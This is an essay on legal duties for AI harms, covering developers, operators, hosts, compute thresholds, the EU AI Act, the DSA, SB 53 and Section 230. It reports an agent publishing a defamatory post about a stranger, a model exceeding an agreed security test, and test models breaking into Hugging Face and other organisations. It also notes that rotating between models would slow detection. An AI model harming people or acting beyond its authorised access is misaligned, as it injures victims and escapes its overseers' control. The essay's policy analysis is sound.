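The two cases call for controls in different places because the operators had different intentions and one of the abilities was much scarcer than the other. MJ Rathbun's operator was probably careless, and almost any model can write an insulting post, so the controls most likely to help were those around the agent's login, with the hosting platform as a backup. The spies intended harm and needed a model good enough to find its way through a company's network, which gave the model's developer more power over them than it would have over the author of a blog post.

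If the operator of MJ Rathbun did order the attack, deployment settings would not have stopped it, and GitHub becomes the first party with any reason to refuse. Access controls would be no more useful in that case, because an angry person can write 1,100 words without a model. An honest security firm would pass every identity check even if its agent went beyond an agreed test, as Claude did in AISI's exercise. The firm needs network restrictions and someone watching the run.

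The hobbyist's set-up would also have made the spies harder to catch. Anthropic could see a pattern because so much of the work went through Claude. If the group had rotated between several companies' models, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, each company would have seen fewer requests and fewer of the steps, and detection would probably have taken longer. If the group had used a downloaded model, no developer would have been watching. In 2025 a downloaded model might have made a noticeably weaker agent, but the downloadable Kimi K3.1 Pro now roughly matches Claude Mythos 5 in simulated attacks.

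## Should the law put duties on the developer, the operator, the platform or the publisher?

MJ Rathbun's operator could have prevented the attack on Shambaugh by reading one blog post, but had little reason to because the harm fell on someone else. A legal duty can create a reason, and lawmakers can place that duty on the developer, the operator, the hosting platform or the publisher (whoever puts the content before the public). The operator of a blogging agent is usually its publisher too, even if they never read the posts. Much of the debate about the most capable AI has instead been about whether the law should regulate models, uses or companies.

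### Duties on the most capable models

Only a few companies can train a leading model, so a law aimed at them would give regulators few parties to supervise. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that supporters of model-based rules want these companies to carry the burden so that everyone else can use the technology freely.

The law then has to define which models it covers. The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, points out that compute correlates strongly with ability for a given type of model and is fairly easy to measure, and that a compute threshold exempts small developers because they can't afford enough compute to reach it. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators can roughly predict what a training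 run will produce and prepare for it.

Training-compute thresholds work less well than they used to. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have set the threshold at 10²⁶. Around the same time, OpenAI released o1 and a smaller version, o1-mini, which got better results by using more computation on each answer. O1-mini beat many leading models at coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Ansari estimates that an ability that would take 10²⁶ training operations might take only 10²⁴ if the model makes repeated attempts and reasons for longer.

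Ball and Ramakrishnan list further difficulties, such as deciding whether to count failed training runs or the computing used to generate training data. The law could name dangerous abilities instead, but that would give developers a reason not to look for them.

### Duties on harmful uses, and better defences

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think regulators are right to concentrate on how people use AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that the main defences against misuse have to be downstream of the model, because harm depends on context that the model lacks. The steps of a phishing attack, for example, can each look harmless without that context. Email filters and browser warnings work against the finished attack, whoever wrote it.

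They oppose what they call nonproliferation, which includes licences for building powerful AI and bans on open weights. If safety depends on a few companies keeping control, one leak or one cheaper training method can defeat it. They prefer resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. But they accept some duties on developers, including transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

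The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* sets out three features that make an intervention harder to justify: it acts on anticipated harm, it restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. The export directive against Fable 5, issued a month later, had all three features.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, but they say it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US government is bad at this. They also expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks. A rule for five companies may have large gaps and still take effect sooner than a programme to improve the defences of thousands of hospitals.

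Laws on use can also burden far more people than laws on models. HB 1709, a Texas bill from 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected someone's access to jobs, loans or other services. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, an employer might have needed both just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Narayanan and Kapoor might not defend such a bill, since they warn against classing whole fields, such as insurance or hiring, as high-risk.

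The objection to putting a duty on users is stronger when a model deceives or defrauds them. Users can't be expected to find a flaw that arose in training, so the duty would do little good.

### Duties on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large AI companies as organisations, with an illustrative threshold of $1 billion a year spent on AI research and development. They compare AI companies with banks, where a failure in procedures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. A drug, by contrast, doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve it once.

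Rules for the whole company could cover a stolen algorithm, sabotage by an employee, or a model used only internally. The break-ins by models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic support this approach, because much of what went wrong was in how people set up and monitored the tests. Spending also changes more slowly than technology, and legislators can understand it without knowing how a model works.

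A spending threshold would not cover a company that trains a dangerous model cheaply. A national law would also be hard to enforce against a foreign developer that publishes weights, and model-based rules have the same problem.

### Duties that tighten with the danger

Another approach bases the duty on how hard a release is to reverse and how strong the evidence of danger is. Access through an API would face the lightest conditions because the developer can withdraw it. Publishing weights would face the strictest, at least for models that could help someone cause a catastrophe. Supporters would give defenders early access, with a path to general release. They would start controls on biological weapons at physical bottlenecks such as DNA orders and specialised equipment, which matter whatever model an attacker has.

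This fits the differences between served and downloaded models better than one rule for both. But for downloaded models it has to rely on tests before release, since evidence from misuse would come too late. If a test finds that a model is too dangerous to release, the regulator also has to ask whether its developer may keep using it internally.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave a more general answer, that liability should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. That party will then take a precaution if it costs less than the damages it would otherwise expect to pay.

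Suppose an unsupervised agent has a 2% chance each year of publishing a false attack that does $20,000 of damage. The expected harm is $400 a year. The operator can prevent 90% of it, or $360, by spending $100 worth of time reading the agent's posts. An operator who is liable for the full damage will therefore read them.

The developer would have to check what every customer writes about real people, most of which is legitimate. A developer made liable by law could require operators by contract to review their posts, but it would struggle to see which ones did. It might instead block its model from writing about named people. The host can't read everything in advance either, but it can easily remove a post after a complaint. It therefore makes sense to give the operator a duty to review posts before publication and the host a duty to respond to complaints afterwards.

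For other harms, a different party can prevent the damage at the lowest cost. A software company can often repair a flaw for less than it would cost an AI developer to stop every attacker from finding it. If a model has a rare and dangerous ability, its developer may be the only party that can keep that ability from attackers.

Some people want to limit developers' liability in exchange for other duties. Dean Ball, who wrote the company-based proposal with Ramakrishnan, has suggested protecting developers from lawsuits over their users' misuse if they meet the standards of a private oversight body. According to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a discussion of the idea, the government would license and review these bodies but put few limits on how they worked. The arrangement, which Ball intends to be temporary, would give developers certainty but might leave a victim with nobody to sue.

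### When nobody can find the operator

Now suppose the operator rents a model under a false name and posts on someone else's site. The table uses the same numbers and assumes an operator who cares only about money.

| Operator | Expected damages avoided by reading | Cost of reading | Does the operator read? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim can always find them, and they can pay in full | $360 | $100 | Yes |
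| Victim finds them one time in ten | $36 | $100 | No |
| Victim can always find them, but they have only $5,000 | $90 | $100 | No |

The operator is still the cheapest preventer, but the threat of a lawsuit no longer works. Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay "judgment-proof".

The law then needs a second party to put duties on. The company that rents out the model could verify its customers or require insurance. But the victim may not know which company that was, and an operator who downloaded a model may not have rented one at all. The host is the only party the victim can always identify.

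Making the host fully liable would be a mistake, though. A single blog post earns a host almost nothing, so the host would remove anything that attracted a complaint, or refuse users who wouldn't show a passport. Whistleblowers and honest critics would lose their anonymity. It seems better to make the host liable only if it ignores a well-founded complaint, or if it fails to keep a working contact for an account it knows is automated. Some victims would still go without compensation from the host, but a small insurance fund paid for by model providers could cover them.

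It also helps to separate compensation from other remedies. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between stopping a harm, correcting it, paying for it and preventing it. For an attack like the one on Shambaugh, the host can stop the harm fastest, the operator can retract the claims, and any party with money can pay compensation. The paper also describes the "many hands" problem, in which so many parties contribute to a result that each can blame the others. Naming one party for each remedy would make it harder to shift the blame.

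### The EU AI Act

EU law puts most of its current AI duties on developers. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content for every general-purpose model. Developers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission. They must also assess and reduce risks at EU level, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*.

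The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, get access to models, order corrections, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also order a developer to take a model off the market, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

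The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October it was looking into the incidents in which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into three other organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Early in December the Commission was reportedly preparing formal investigations, which might open that month or in January. Officially, it was still assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

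The companies have a serious defence in Article 2, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Nobody planned these tests as real-world tests, but they had real-world effects. The Commission can also point out that Article 55 covers risks arising from a model's "development". If the exemption applies, the Act's strictest duties may not cover the period when these break-ins happened.

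Operators, which the Act calls deployers, have far fewer duties for now. Freshfields explains that deployers of high-risk systems must monitor them and follow the instructions for use. But the rules for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, now apply only from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. A gardening blog wouldn't be high-risk anyway, so the garden-tool company currently has few duties under the Act beyond following the labelling rules and a few outright prohibitions.

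### The Digital Services Act

A different EU law, the Digital Services Act, governs platforms. A host isn't liable for a user's illegal post unless it knows about the post and fails to remove it promptly. It must give people a way to report illegal content and must explain its removals. Governments may not require hosts to monitor everything users post. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the wider risks of their services. The maximum fine under the law is 6% of worldwide turnover.

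This applies whether a person or an agent wrote the post. If the garden-tool company's agent defames the gardener, the gardener can notify the blog host, which then risks liability if it does nothing. The host can leave up a post that is merely unpleasant.

In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the law. It fined X €120 million, partly because X's blue tick misled users about which accounts it had verified. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of its chatbot Grok, which had produced sexualised images of real people. X and the maker of Grok belonged to the same group, so it was harder for either to blame the other.

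A December 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice comes closer to the case of an anonymous operator. An unknown person had placed an advertisement on a Romanian site falsely offering a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had copied it. The court held that the site shared responsibility under data protection law. It had to identify advertisements containing sensitive personal data before publishing them, and check that the advertiser was the person shown or had that person's consent. The usual protection for hosts didn't remove this duty.

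The case, *Russmedia*, concerned an advertising site and especially sensitive data, so it doesn't require every blog host to check every post about a private person. But it shows how a court can move a duty to the platform when the person responsible can't be found, and how doing so reduces users' anonymity.

### California and US platform immunity

California passed a lighter law, SB 53, after the veto of SB 1047. It has been in effect since January 2026 and covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must report certain serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

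SB 53 mostly requires a company to disclose its own safety standards and keep to them. It doesn't set a required level of safety, so it protects the public only if the company's standards are good. It also concentrates on catastrophes, so it doesn't cover a false blog post. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Commission can amend the EU's thresholds itself, while SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment.

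For ordinary posts, the more important US law is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Since 1996 it has prevented courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This protection usually continues after a complaint, so GitHub would probably have been immune if Shambaugh had sued it over the agent's post. Under EU law, a notice could have ended GitHub's protection.

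The protection covers only information from another party, so anyone responsible, even in part, for creating the content can't claim it. The operator who set up MJ Rathbun and told it to blog would have a hard time arguing that the posts came from somebody else. A model's developer has a similar problem because its model generated the words, but the developer can reply that the user's instructions produced them.

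An early defamation case left the question open. A journalist using ChatGPT had received a false statement that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without relying on Section 230. It found that the journalist hadn't taken the claim as fact, that OpenAI hadn't been negligent, and that Walters had suffered no damage. An agent's blog post differs on at least two of these points, because strangers read it and some believe it.

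A US victim can sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to order the host to identify them. Many courts first require evidence that the claim is sound, which protects critics from lawsuits meant to intimidate them. The victim pays for a lawyer and may learn only a disposable email address.

| Law | Who has the duty | What it requires | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models | Developers | Documentation; risk reduction and incident reports for the most capable models | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
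| EU AI Act, uses | Professional operators | Some labels now; high-risk duties from December 2027 | €15 million or 3% of turnover for most breaches |
| Digital Services Act | Hosts and platforms | Action on illegal content after notice; risk assessments by the largest platforms | 6% of turnover |
| SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | A public safety framework and incident reports | $1 million per violation |
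| Section 230 | Nobody | It protects hosts from most claims over users' content | None |

### Gaps and overlaps

A private person who runs an agent can fall outside the AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in "a personal non-professional activity". MJ Rathbun's operator described running the agent as a hobby, but a court might decide that a public campaign against a stranger isn't purely personal. In 2003 the Court of Justice refused to treat a public web page as a purely personal activity under data protection law, though the AI Act is worded differently. Even if the operator counted as a deployer, the Act would have required little of them beyond a label. Defamation law would still apply, but Shambaugh would have to find the operator to use it.

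The EU's updated rules on defective products fill only part of this gap. They treat software as a product and are due to cover products sold after 9 December 2026. A victim won't have to prove that the maker was careless. The rules compensate injury, damaged property and lost data, but not damage to a reputation. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

Incident reporting also has gaps. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that US state laws may not be suited to incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, and that the EU's reporting duty has important limits. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog, according to 高.

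Overlapping duties can also leave nobody acting. A developer may assume that the operator will restrict an agent's tools, while the operator assumes that the developer's safeguards make this unnecessary. In the tests that led to Anthropic's break-ins, the company similarly relied largely on an environment that a partner had configured. A contract should specify who checks that the network is closed, and the other party should ask for proof.

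The AI Office has opened a channel for companies that build on a model to complain about its developer, for instance over missing documentation. This helps companies that know what they need, but most companies probably assume that what they received is enough.

### Where the views really part

People who disagree about the law often agree that developers should report incidents and that defenders need help. They differ more about how bad the worst misuse could be. Narayanan and Kapoor say that terrorists may well use AI, but that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, and that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis. If the typical harm is fraud or defamation, courts can deal with much of it afterwards. The best argument for duties that apply before release is that even the richest AI company couldn't pay the damages for a pandemic. Like the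 operator with $5,000, it would be judgment-proof, so the threat of a lawsuit wouldn't make it careful enough.

The second disagreement is about how well later defences work. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and that defenders benefited because they had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems. This is an important precedent, but Project Glasswing's backlog of unrepaired flaws is a reason for caution.

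Some also doubt that regulators can judge the models. Ball and Ramakrishnan complain that the government lacks technical expertise, and the Cato Institute thinks existing institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate the most serious AI risks. A report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* found the EU AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. National authorities will supervise many operators, but by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the EU's 27 member states had told the Commission about their contact point.

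A spending threshold makes it easier to decide which companies a law covers, but someone still has to judge whether their precautions are good enough. Outside auditors could do some of this. In May 2026 Ball, who advised the Trump White House, and Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House, called for mandatory safety audits of the most capable models, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-Ball-Buchanan-Bipartisan-AI-Security-May-2026* (2026).

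Another option is an industry body like the one that regulates American stockbrokers. In a proposal published by Lawfare, the body's rules would bind every developer of the most advanced models, a government agency would supervise it, and companies could appeal to that agency and then to a federal court. Such a body could pay for the experts that governments struggle to hire. But most of those experts would come from the companies they were judging, so the agency would need enough expertise of its own to overrule the body.
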